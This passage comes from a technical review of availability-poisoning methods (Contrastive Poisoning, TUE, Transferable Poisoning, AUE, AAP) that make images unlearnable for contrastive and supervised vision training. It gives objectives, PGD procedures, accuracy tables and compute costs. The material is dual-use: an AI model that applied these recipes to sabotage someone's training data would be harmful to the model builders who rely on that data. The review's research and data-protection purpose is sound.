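The class-wise form is harder to explain. At a temperature of 0.5, a pattern shared by all dogs can still lower the loss substantially, even though the task is to tell images apart and the pattern cannot distinguish one dog from another. SimCLR with a batch of 512 compares each view with its partner and 1,022 negatives, about 100 of which belong to the same class in a ten-class dataset. An encoder that used only the class pattern, giving similarity 1 within a class and 0 between classes, would have a loss of about 5.42. An ideal encoder that gave every image its own direction, at similarity 0 to all the others, would reach 4.94, and one that gave every image the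 same vector would stay at 6.93. The class pattern alone thus provides about three quarters of the reduction from 6.93 to 4.94.

These results also help to settle why label-based poisons fail. Class-wise CP is tied to the classes as closely as noise can be, yet it lowers SimCLR's accuracy by about 24 points. Noise that clusters by class can therefore poison contrastive training, as long as it survives the augmentations. Wang and colleagues point out that greyscale views suppress low-frequency patterns (smooth changes over large areas), and that noise which works against contrastive learning tends to be finer-grained. The evidence therefore supports the explanation based on augmentations better than the one based on labels. Sample-wise CP shows that effective noise doesn't need to cluster by class either. He and colleagues repeated the test that Yu and colleagues had applied to label-based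 noise, and found that a linear classifier could not separate sample-wise CP noise by class.

It is less clear why SimCLR suffers more than MoCo and BYOL. He et al. think the momentum encoder makes the poisoner's task harder, because the noise has to make two views match through two different networks. Wang et al. re-ran sample-wise CP, and their results support this. They included SimSiam, which has no negatives, like BYOL, but also has no momentum encoder. Noise made with SimCLR left SimSiam at 29.2% accuracy, MoCo at 69.3% and BYOL at 79.5%. If the lack of negatives protected BYOL, it should have protected SimSiam too.

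However, the temperature may also play a part. He and colleagues ran SimCLR at 0.5 and MoCo at 0.2, and Robinson and colleagues found that higher temperatures lead encoders to rely on the easiest feature. Even without poisoning, the two algorithms differ in how much they neglect useful features, which *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes as severe in SimCLR and milder in MoCo v2. In one of its tests, on CIFAR images combined with a second, simple dataset, SimCLR scored 0.10 on the CIFAR part and MoCo v2 scored 0.77. No experiment on CP has varied the temperature and the momentum encoder separately.

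### Clean images in the training set

All the results so far assume that every training image is poisoned. He et al. also poisoned only part of CIFAR-10, trained SimCLR on the mixture, and compared the result with SimCLR trained on the clean part alone. The comparison is needed because poisoning 80% of the images leaves only a fifth of them clean, and that loss would reduce accuracy even if the poisoned images were blank.

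| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Clean part plus sample-wise CP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | −6.4 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | −1.5 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | +0.2 |

Poisoning four fifths of the images lowers accuracy by 19.6 points from the clean result of 91.8%. The missing clean images account for 13.2 of those points, and the poison for the other 6.4. The poison itself lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when half of the data is poisoned, and has no effect on accuracy when a fifth is.

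He et al. stress that the effect fades gradually as less of the data is poisoned. They see this as an advantage because a poisoner can control the damage by choosing how much to poison. Most of the gradual decline comes from the change in the number of clean images, so any method that made images useless would produce it.

Adding images with class-wise CP noise to the clean data raised SimCLR's accuracy. With 80% of the data poisoned, SimCLR reached 80.7%, compared with 78.6% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The gain was 1.6 points with 20% poisoned and 1.2 points with 50% poisoned, so a trainer who found class-wise CP in half of a dataset would do better to keep those images than to discard them.

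Under SimCLR, images with sample-wise CP harm what the encoder learns from clean images, provided that the poisoned images make up most of the training set. Label-based poisons don't have this effect in supervised training. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues applied eight such poisons to 80% of CIFAR-10, a supervised network trained on the mixture scored between 85.7% and 88.1%, compared with 77.4% when trained on the clean fifth alone, so the poisoned images were useful extra data.

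A saboteur therefore needs control over nearly the whole dataset. He et al. explicitly assume that the poisoner can usually alter between 50% and 100% of the images. If an owner contributes only a few hundred pictures to a collection of millions, the collector's model will still work, and its average accuracy over all test images doesn't measure whether it learned anything from that owner's pictures.

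The procedure optimises the noise over batches drawn from the dataset that the trainer will use, so the poisoner in the experiments has access to all of the images. A company about to release a dataset would have that access. A person posting holiday photographs one by one would have to compute the noise using substitutes for everyone else's pictures.

Class-wise noise also requires labels, and it is easier to undo. Huang, Styborski and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because averaging the images of a class recovers the shared pattern. In defence tests by He and colleagues, adding a little random noise to the training images restored most of the lost accuracy. These weaknesses have to be weighed against the small advantage of class-wise noise when the algorithm is unknown.

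It is unclear how well the results hold for larger images. Nearly all the experiments use 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR images, and He and colleagues tested ImageNet-100 only with SimCLR. Even on CIFAR-10, re-runs by other groups disagree. For SimCLR on sample-wise CP, Wang and colleagues measured 38.7% accuracy, in line with the original 44.9%, but Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured 73.1%. Huang, Styborski and colleagues trained for 400 passes through the data and the other two groups for 1,000, but it is unclear whether this caused the difference.

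On ImageNet-100, by contrast, Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured 18.8% accuracy under CP, far below the original 48.2%. To save time, they had generated CP noise for only a fifth of the images, so the low figure probably reflects a smaller training set as well as the poison. A model trained on a subset of the same size with error-minimising noise, which barely affects SimCLR on CIFAR-10, reached 50.0%. Compared with that result, CP lowered accuracy by about 31 points, against 21 in the original experiment.

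## 2022–2024: One poison against both supervised and contrastive training

Error-minimising noise ruins an ordinary supervised classifier but hardly affects SimCLR, so a trainer can avoid most of the damage by learning the features contrastively and adding the labels afterwards. With enough computing time, the trainer can also train a model each way and keep the better one.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge a poison by the most successful of several training methods, and call the result its worst-case unlearnability. The poisoner's problem becomes

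$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{k}\ \mathrm{acc}\big(A_k(\mathcal{D}_\delta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_\delta$ is the poisoned dataset, $A_k$ is the $k$-th training method and acc is accuracy on clean test images. They use five methods: supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. An average over the five can mislead. Contrastive Poisoning (CP) made with SimCLR left them at 94.5%, 38.7%, 69.3%, 79.5% and 29.2% on CIFAR-10. The average is 62.2%, which looks like a working poison, but a trainer who tries all five ends up with 94.5%.

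The measure assumes that the trainer can tell which model is best. The trainer needs some clean labelled images to do this, because a network that has learned only the noise does well on any image that contains it.

### Contrastive noise against a supervised classifier

He and colleagues present CP as a poison for both supervised and contrastive training. In their experiment, class-wise CP reduced a supervised classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, which is chance. Three later groups found CP almost harmless to supervised training: Ren, Xu and colleagues (*Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, 2022); Liu, Backes and Zhang (*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, 2023); and Wang and colleagues. Their classifiers reached 93.8% to 95.5% accuracy on clean images. The table gives supervised accuracy under CP, in per cent.

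| Measured by | Form of CP | Made with SimCLR | Made with MoCo | Made with BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Class-wise | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Ren and colleagues | Sample-wise | 92.9 | 92.6 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Sample-wise | 94.5 | 94.5 | 11.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Sample-wise | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.7 |

Whether the noise is class-wise or sample-wise explains nearly all of this. A classifier can predict the label from a class-wise pattern alone. When Ren and colleagues plotted sample-wise CP noise in two dimensions, the classes were mixed together. Such noise doesn't help a supervised network predict "dog", so the network still has to learn what dogs look like.

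The 11.0% that Wang and colleagues measured with BYOL doesn't fit the other results. Liu and colleagues got 93.7% for what should be the same poison, and on CIFAR-100 Wang and colleagues got 74.7%, close to the clean 77.4%. A class-wise poison would produce a figure like 11.0%, but Wang and colleagues write that they focus on sample-wise attacks, and the difference remains unexplained.

Class-wise CP thus already poisoned both supervised and contrastive training, but it is easy to undo because all images of a class share the same pattern. Later methods were designed to poison both without a shared pattern.

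### Adding a term for class separability

Ren and colleagues start from the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, which consists of random clusters of points and poisons supervised training without a surrogate model. The noise works on any image because only its relation to the label matters. But it comes from a sampling procedure that has no gradient, so a poisoner can't optimise it together with a contrastive loss. Ren and colleagues replace this procedure with the Classwise Separability Discriminant, a quantity that gradient descent can lower.

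For each class $k$, take the average of its perturbations, the centroid $c_k$. The spread $\sigma_k$ is the average distance of the class's perturbations from $c_k$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centroids of classes $i$ and $j$. With $M$ classes, the discriminant is

$$\mathcal{L}_{S}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

For example, if two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centroids are 10 apart, the discriminant is $(1+1)/10=0.2$. If the centroids are only 2 apart, it is 1.0, and the clusters overlap. Lower values mean tighter clusters that are further apart, which even a linear classifier can separate.

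Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) adds this term to the objective of CP:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\,f_\theta(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{S}\big(\{\delta_i,y_i\}\big)$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the random augmentations that produce the two views, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. As in CP, the poisoner alternates between updating the encoder and updating the noise. The encoder update uses only the contrastive loss, since the discriminant contains no network weights. The noise update uses PGD to lower both terms. The resulting patterns have some features shared across their class and some specific to their image.

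The discriminant makes the poison effective against supervised training. TUE reduced supervised accuracy to between 10.0% and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 92% under Ren and colleagues' version of CP, and to about 1% on CIFAR-100. TUE harmed contrastive training less than CP did, because the same small perturbation budget has to hold two kinds of pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 47.8% under CP to 52.4% under TUE for SimCLR, from 30.4% to 35.6% for SimSiam, and much more for MoCo, from 44.2% to 63.4%.

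Since the discriminant does not depend on the images, a poisoner can reuse the noise. Ren and colleagues exchanged perturbations between CIFAR-100 images before training a classifier. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 21.6% after an exchange within classes and to 35.5% after one between classes. With TUE noise made using SimCLR, accuracy stayed at or below 1.2%. They then added noise computed on CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, and the classifier reached 27.6% with error-minimising noise and 9.8% with TUE. For datasets with more images or classes than the original, they made extra perturbations by blending existing ones. This would suit an owner whose collection keeps growing, but the tests cover only supervised training. The part of the noise that targets contrastive training was optimised for each image, so it may not work on other images.

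In Ren and colleagues' contrastive tests, the trainer used the same algorithm as the poisoner. When Wang and colleagues varied the trainer's algorithm, BYOL still reached 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against TUE made with SimCLR. TUE made with MoCo was more consistent across training algorithms, none of which exceeded 60.1%. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the strong result with SimSiam. When poisoner and trainer both used SimSiam, accuracy was 81.8% on CIFAR-10, though 10.3% on CIFAR-100.

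### Alternating two losses on one network

Transferable Poisoning tackles the transfer between contrastive algorithms first. Instead of the loss of any particular algorithm, Liu and colleagues minimise alignment and uniformity directly, as properties that contrastive algorithms have in common:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{a}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{b}\big)$$

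The superscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the two sets of augmented views, and the default $\lambda$ is 1. For supervised training they use ordinary error-minimising noise. One backbone serves both losses, with a separate last layer for each, and every round has four parts:

1. The poisoner trains the backbone and the contrastive layer on the poisoned images, using the alignment and uniformity loss.
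2. With the network fixed, PGD changes the noise to lower that loss.
3. The poisoner trains the same backbone with the classification layer, using the labels and the cross-entropy loss.
4. With the network fixed again, PGD changes the noise to lower the cross-entropy.

A simpler method is to compute a supervised poison and a contrastive poison separately and add them. Liu and colleagues tested this and other combinations on CIFAR-10. Their tests include supervised contrastive learning, which uses SimCLR's strong augmentations but needs labels from the start because it treats all images of a class as positives for one another. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the highest accuracy across six training methods.

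| How the poisoner combines the two | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | Highest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisons at half the budget, added | 16.0 | 92.1 | 63.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Two poisons at full budget, added and clipped | 16.5 | 90.3 | 47.3 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| Alternating, with two separate networks | 17.7 | 84.1 | 50.5 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| Alternating, with adversarial supervised noise | 6.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
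| Alternating, with one shared backbone | 37.3 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

Adding a finished supervised poison to a finished contrastive one keeps the supervised effect but loses most of the contrastive effect. Liu and colleagues think that noise computed on one network acts like random noise on an unrelated one, and that the contrastive poison is more easily disturbed. Transferable Poisoning uses a shared backbone, which weakens the supervised effect somewhat. A supervised network trained on it reaches 37.3% accuracy, higher than on any other poison in the table. But no other training method does much better than that on Transferable Poisoning, and the relevant measure is the worst case, meaning the highest accuracy that any training method reaches.

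The method changed between versions of *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, which matters when comparing results. The first version restricted the noise to high-frequency features and reported 32.6% accuracy for the best trainer on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues describe that version as contrastive noise combined with adversarial poisoning. Liu and colleagues' 2024 revision uses the shared backbone and reports 41.7%, with supervised contrastive learning among the trainers.

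### Label-based noise under contrastive augmentations

Supervised contrastive learning also helps show whether label-based noise fails against SimCLR because of the missing labels or because of the augmentations. It uses both labels and strong augmentations, yet it reached 89.0% on error-minimising noise in Liu and colleagues' test, almost the same as SimCLR. If missing labels were the reason, the noise should have worked against supervised contrastive learning. TUE fails against it too, at 84.2%, and TUE's discriminant measures how well the noise separates the classes only before cropping and recolouring.

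If SimCLR's protection comes from its augmentations, a poisoner may be able to keep the label-based loss, which takes little compute, and change only the augmentations. Wang and colleagues presented this idea at NeurIPS in 2024, and their February preprint gives the detailed results. Supervised training normally uses mild crops and flips. Wang and colleagues replace these with SimCLR's resized crops, colour changes and greyscale, with a strength $s$ from 0 to 1.

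They began by training a supervised ResNet-18 on clean images under the strong augmentations and computing the cross-entropy and InfoNCE losses at each checkpoint. The two losses fell together, although training minimized only the cross-entropy.

The reason is easiest to see in the simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyse. Let the classifier be a feature extractor with vectors of length one, followed by an invertible square matrix $W$. Suppose the supervised loss, here the mean squared error, is close to zero:

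- Two augmented views of one dog must both produce an output close to "dog". Because $W$ is invertible, similar outputs require similar features, so the two views lie close together.
- A dog and a cat must produce outputs that are far apart. $W$ stretches distances by at most its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, so their features must be some way apart too. In the limit of zero error, their cosine similarity is at most $1-1/\sigma_1^2$.
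- Two different dogs may have identical features, because the supervised loss can reach zero without any difference between them.

With a single negative, the contrastive loss is therefore low when the negative comes from another class. When it comes from the same class, the bound is no better than chance, which is why Wang and colleagues call the inequality loose. The inequality also requires exactly as many feature dimensions as classes, but a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes. The proof makes the observation plausible but does not cover the networks in the experiments.

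Separating images within a class, such as two dogs, matters less to SimCLR's loss when there are more classes. With ten classes and a batch of 512, an encoder that separates only the classes achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in the loss. With a hundred classes and the same batch size, only about eight of the 1,022 negatives share the image's class. Separating only the classes then gives a loss of about 4.99, close to the ideal of 4.94, and achieves about 97% of the possible reduction. A supervised loss should therefore be a very good substitute for a contrastive one on datasets with many classes.

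Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE) applies the change to error-minimising noise:

$$\min_{f}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\big(\pi(x+\delta),\,y;\,f\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random strong augmentation and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ is the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, one round works like this:

1. With the noise fixed, the poisoner trains the classifier for 391 batches of 128 images, about one pass through the data. Each image gets its noise first and a random augmentation second.
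2. With the classifier fixed, the poisoner draws another 391 batches and takes five PGD steps on each. Every step draws a new augmentation, sends the gradient back through it and moves each pixel by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy.

After 60 rounds the poisoner keeps the noise and throws the classifier away.

Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP) makes the same change to adversarial poisoning:

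1. The poisoner trains a classifier on clean images for 40 passes under strong augmentations, then freezes it.
2. For each image, the poisoner takes 250 PGD steps of a hundredth of the budget, again with a new augmentation each time. In the targeted form, the wrong class is always the next one in the list, so that every image of class 3 moves towards class 4.

The augmentations make a large difference to AUE. SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.5% with augmentation strength $s=0$, 64.1% at $s=0.2$, and 52.4% at $s=0.6$, the value Wang and colleagues chose. Supervised accuracy rose slightly with strength, ending at 18.9%.

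Nearly all of this comes from greyscale. Strengthening greyscale alone brought SimCLR to 58.7%, while strengthening only the colour changes left it at 79.4%, only the crops at 88.7%, and both together at 87.7%. Stronger greyscale forces the noise to work without its colour, so the optimisation produces finer patterns. However, greyscale alone did nothing for targeted AAP, which was at 52.3% without any strengthening. Crops alone brought it to 44.9%, and all three together brought it to 39.1%.

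Contrastive training is still harder to poison than supervised training. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, AUE held supervised accuracy to 34.5% but left SimCLR at 84.8%, so a data owner who uses fainter noise loses protection against contrastive training first.

### The best trainer against each poison

Wang et al. and Liu et al. both tested all of these poisons against the same five training methods. The table gives the highest of the five accuracies, in per cent, so a lower number means a more effective poison. The brackets show the algorithm the poisoner used.

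| Poison | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 94.6 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 53.8 | 76.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Sample-wise CP (SimCLR) | 94.5 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| TUE (SimCLR) | 79.5 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 55.4 |
| TUE (MoCo) | 60.1 | – | 22.3 | – |
| Transferable Poisoning | 61.8 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
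| AUE | 58.2 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 63.2 |
| Targeted AAP | 43.3 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Untargeted AAP | 35.5 | 41.6 | – | – |

Each group reports that its own method performs best. Wang and colleagues probably tested the older version of Transferable Poisoning, since they cite the 2023 preprint, which would explain its lower ranking in their results. They generated the poison with SimCLR, and it did well against SimCLR, at 31.4%, but badly against BYOL, at 61.8%. The alignment and uniformity loss is meant to fix this weakness.

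The results for AUE on CIFAR-100 are much harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that SimCLR reached 61.1% accuracy on the poisoned images, against 63.5% on clean ones, while a supervised network reached 3.4%. Wang and colleagues measured 13.6% for SimCLR and 6.9% for supervised training. Liu and colleagues' results resemble those for ordinary error-minimising noise, as if the poison had been made without the strong augmentations. On CIFAR-10 the two groups' results for AUE roughly agree, including those for supervised contrastive learning (31.5% and 32.8%).

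AAP is the safest choice on this evidence. The two groups' figures for the targeted form differ by about five points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on CIFAR-100, and both groups report accuracy below 50% for every training method on CIFAR-10. The untargeted form is stronger, but generating it is unstable, and both groups made it only for CIFAR-10.

It is less clear how much the strong augmentations strengthen adversarial poisons. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the best training method reached only 44.0% accuracy against plain untargeted adversarial poisoning from 2021, compared with 58.2% against AUE. A 2023 variant that computes the adversarial noise against several saved checkpoints of the classifier reduced accuracy to 42.8%, about the same as targeted AAP. Liu and colleagues found the plain targeted form much weaker, with accuracy at 76.7%. Both groups trained the linear layer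 on poisoned images, so low accuracy after contrastive training does not necessarily mean that the poison damaged the features.

The evidence for larger images is thinner, since Wang and colleagues report ImageNet-100 results for only their own two methods. AUE held accuracy to between 4.7% and 7.5% across all five training methods, and targeted AAP held it to 24.8% or less, while clean training reached up to 77.8%. This is a far better result for the poisoner than on CIFAR-10, and it fits the calculation for a hundred classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that AUE suits datasets with many classes and high resolution, and AAP suits small ones.

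The comparison on medium-sized images doesn't settle whether that rule holds. On Mini-ImageNet, which has a hundred classes of 84-by-84-pixel images, Wang and colleagues measured a worst case of 20.4% for AUE, 43.8% for targeted AAP and 48.4% for TUE made with MoCo. Liu and colleagues found the reverse order for AUE and targeted AAP, at 56.8% and 33.0%, and measured 9.3% for their own method. All the figures in this comparison come from these two groups, and a third set of runs on ImageNet-100 would be more useful than another attack.

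In tests on convolutional networks, changing the architecture didn't help the trainer much. With a ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 or MobileNetV2, SimCLR reached 41.4% to 53.4% accuracy on AUE poison made with a ResNet-18. For Transferable Poisoning, the highest of six accuracies stayed between 42.6% and 44.9% across a similar set of networks.

Leaving a few images clean restores much of the lost accuracy. When Wang and colleagues left 5% of the images unpoisoned, supervised accuracy on AUE rose from 18.9% to 75.6%, and SimCLR accuracy rose from 52.4% to 69.7%. Targeted AAP was weaker still, with supervised accuracy of 82.1% and SimCLR accuracy of 76.8%. With 20% of the images clean, supervised accuracy reached 87.6% on AUE and 89.8% on targeted AAP. Liu and colleagues saw the same sharp recovery with Transferable Poisoning. A worst case of 7.5% therefore applies only when every training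 image is poisoned.

### Computing time

An owner who has to keep the share of clean images near zero must poison every new image before releasing it, so speed matters. Wang and colleagues timed each method on CIFAR-sized data with one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. The number of PGD steps per image follows from each method's published settings.

| Poison | Hours | PGD steps per image |
|---|---|---|
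| Sample-wise CP (SimCLR) | 48 | about 3,000 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 16 | – |
| TUE (MoCo) | 8.5 | about 1,000 |
| AUE | 2.7 | about 300 |
| AAP | 2.2 | 250 |

AUE is about eighteen times as fast as CP and three times as fast as TUE. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the contrastive loss, which needs batches of at least 512 images and long training, but much of it comes from the number of steps. TUE, AUE and AAP take roughly 0.9 hours per hundred steps, and only CP is clearly slower, at about 1.6. A contrastive attack that needed only 300 steps would lose most of its speed disadvantage.

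The 8.5-hour figure also applies only to the MoCo version of TUE. Ren and colleagues' settings for SimCLR and SimSiam come to about 4,000 steps per image, four times as many as for MoCo. On ImageNet-100, AUE took about 12 hours and AAP about 10 on a faster card.

AAP also lets an owner poison a single new photograph without changing the earlier ones, because it computes noise one image at a time against a frozen classifier. CP, TUE, Transferable Poisoning and AUE instead optimize the noise and the surrogate together over a whole dataset. To use AAP, the owner needs a classifier trained on clean labelled images of the same classes.

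### The labels come back

Sample-wise CP uses no labels, and it fails against supervised training. Each method that reliably stops supervised training uses labels. Class-wise CP uses them to share noise patterns within each class, TUE uses them in its discriminant, and Transferable Poisoning, AUE and AAP use them in the cross-entropy loss. This is because a supervised shortcut is noise that predicts the label, and the poisoner can't make such noise without some idea of what the label will be.

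Wang and colleagues consider access to labels a reasonable assumption, because a collector may take pictures from known accounts, or steal a commercial dataset and annotate it. The assumption is fair for a company that releases a labelled dataset, since the trainer will most likely use those labels. It is a stronger assumption for somebody who posts holiday photographs. If they compute the noise using places as labels and a stranger labels the pictures by person, the noise won't lower the trainer's loss much unless the same people keep appearing in the same places.

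In the supervised tests of all these methods, the trainer used the poisoner's own classes, so the results can't show how much protection would remain if the trainer used different ones. Wang and colleagues mention one method that tries to work without the trainer's labels, Unlearnable Clusters, which gives similar images the same perturbation regardless of class.

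## 2022–2026: Testing whether the features are damaged or only the classifier trained on them

A low SimCLR score after training on poisoned images can come from poor features or from the linear layer on top of them, and a probe trained on poisoned images does not show which. The difference matters to both the attacker and the trainer because a linear layer is easy to replace, while repairing a damaged encoder requires new training data.

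### Clean and poisoned probes

Wang and colleagues train their probe on the same poisoned images the encoder was trained on, while He and colleagues train theirs on clean images, which for CIFAR-10 are all 50,000 originals.

The two results can be far apart. Suppose an encoder represents each picture with two numbers, one for shape and one for texture. Clean dogs are at (1, 1) and clean cats at (−1, −1). Adversarial poisoning has added cat texture to the dogs and dog texture to the cats, so poisoned dogs are at (1, −3) and poisoned cats at (−1, 3).

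- A linear layer trained on the poisoned pictures learns the score "shape minus three times texture", which is positive for dogs. A clean dog then scores 1 − 3 = −2 and a clean cat scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the layer gets both wrong.
- A linear layer trained on clean pictures learns "shape plus texture". The dog scores 2 and the cat −2, and both are right.

The same encoder gets 0% with one probe and 100% with the other. If the encoder had mapped clean dogs and clean cats to the same two numbers, neither probe could have separated them.

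The published SimCLR accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, fit this picture at first sight.

| Training images | Clean probe, He and colleagues | Poisoned probe, Wang and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| Error-minimising noise | 91.3 | 89.0 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 81.5 | 48.4 | 33.1 |
| Sample-wise CP | 44.9 | 38.7 | 6.2 |

These numbers come from different experiments. The training settings are nearly identical, including the same batch size, temperature and probe learning rate, but each group generated its own poison. He and colleagues also call theirs simply "adversarial poisoning", while the 48.4% is for the targeted form.

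Wang and colleagues ran the better-controlled comparison in an appendix, keeping the poisoned SimCLR encoders fixed and changing only the images used to train the probe. Accuracy under CP and TUE was about the same whether those images were poisoned or clean. Clean images raised accuracy for plain adversarial poisoning, the variant computed against several checkpoints, and their own two attacks, AUE and AAP. They plot these results but do not state the size of the recovery in the text.

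So the protocol explains a good part of the 33 points for adversarial poisoning, but probably little of the six points for CP, which look more like ordinary variation between runs. It can't explain all of the 33 points, because Liu and colleagues also used a poisoned probe, and their best trainer still scored 23 points higher against the targeted form than Wang and colleagues' did. Differences in how the two groups made the poison or trained on it must matter too.

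In the appendix, a clean probe does not weaken CP or TUE, which both minimise a contrastive loss. The attacks it does weaken use only a classification loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that contrastive noise disrupts the encoder itself, so that it fails to produce useful features even from clean images, whereas the other attacks mainly leave a mismatch between clean and poisoned features. This qualifies the case for AAP as the safest choice, which rests on poisoned probes. Against a trainer who has some clean labelled images, CP and TUE may be more effective than AAP under contrastive training.

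Wang and colleagues say a trainer would have no clean labelled images if the owner poisons everything before release. But a trainer needs some to pick the best of five models, and could also use them to train a linear layer. The trainer is much less likely to have 50,000 of them, and one with the whole clean dataset would have no reason to use the poisoned one. The protocol of He and colleagues therefore measures features well but doesn't realistically represent what a trainer can do.

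### The score of an untrained network

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied the clean probe to supervised training. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 and saved it after every pass through the data. They froze each saved network and replaced its last layer with one trained on 5,000 clean images. The table gives the best accuracy over all saved networks, in per cent.

| Network trained on | Accuracy with a new last layer |
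|---|---|
| Nothing (random starting weights) | 36.0 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.1 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.6 |
| Synthetic clustered noise | 43.3 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.7 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.8 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 70.0 |

Features from an untrained network are good enough for 36% accuracy (first row), so the floor for a clean probe is 36% rather than the 10% expected from random guessing. By that standard, error-minimising noise nearly wipes out supervised features, while adversarial poisoning leaves much of them intact, even though the network's own last layer does worse than chance. The best network is also easy to miss, because the features peak in the first few passes and then decay with autoregressive and random noise, but keep improving to the end with adversarial poisoning.

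The floor also makes CP look stronger. SimCLR's 44.9% under sample-wise CP is only nine points above a network with random weights. The true margin is probably smaller, because He and colleagues' probe was trained on ten times as many labelled images.

Showing that a poison corrupts representations requires training a probe on clean data and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network. By this test, CP corrupts the features SimCLR learns, even in a harder version where the probe uses clean images from other datasets. Error-minimising noise corrupts the features learned by supervised training, but the test does not show that it corrupts SimCLR's. Adversarial poisoning does moderate damage in both settings, and much of its effect on measured accuracy comes from the last layer.

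Features that survive poisoning may still be of no use to the trainer. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.3% accuracy by training from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, while using the same number of images on a poisoned network gave only 70.0%. The surviving features matter more to an owner concerned about privacy because, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, a model with low test accuracy may still hold usable information about the original images.

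### How far clean features lie from poisoned ones

Another way to study the encoder is to compare its features on clean and poisoned images without training a probe. Wang and colleagues take an encoder that SimCLR has trained on poisoned data and compute the alignment loss $\mathcal{A}$ and the uniformity loss $\mathcal{U}$ twice, on the clean dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and on its poisoned version $\mathcal{D}'$. The differences are the alignment gap and the uniformity gap:

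$$\mathcal{AG}=\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})-\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}'),\qquad \mathcal{UG}=\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D})-\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D}')$$

Both gaps are large for CP, whose noise helps the encoder match views and tell images apart. Wang and colleagues measured the gaps for 16 poisons on CIFAR-10. Several of these are label-based methods from outside contrastive work. Three of those were designed to withstand adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst small perturbation of each image.

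| Poison | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled features | 0.01 | −0.04 | 87.5 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 0.04 | 0.01 | 86.7 |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.07 | 0.09 | 88.8 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 0.07 | 0.03 | 88.8 |
| Synthetic clustered noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 90.6 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 0.11 | 0.13 | 86.9 |
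| Noise from a generator network (DC) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 86.1 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 86.9 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 0.12 | 0.04 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial poisoning, several checkpoints | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3 |
| TUE | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4 |
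| CP | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7 |

Across the 16 poisons, accuracy correlates with both the alignment gap (−0.82) and the uniformity gap (−0.88). Either gap would be enough to separate the ones that work against SimCLR from the ones that don't.

It is much less clear that the gaps measure anything finer than that. Ten of the poisons leave accuracy above 86%, six push it below 49%, and none falls in between, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. When recomputed from the table for the six effective poisons alone, they shrink to about −0.61 and −0.17, and six points are too few to distinguish either from zero. The six also aren't independent, since three are versions of adversarial poisoning and the other three build on a contrastive loss.

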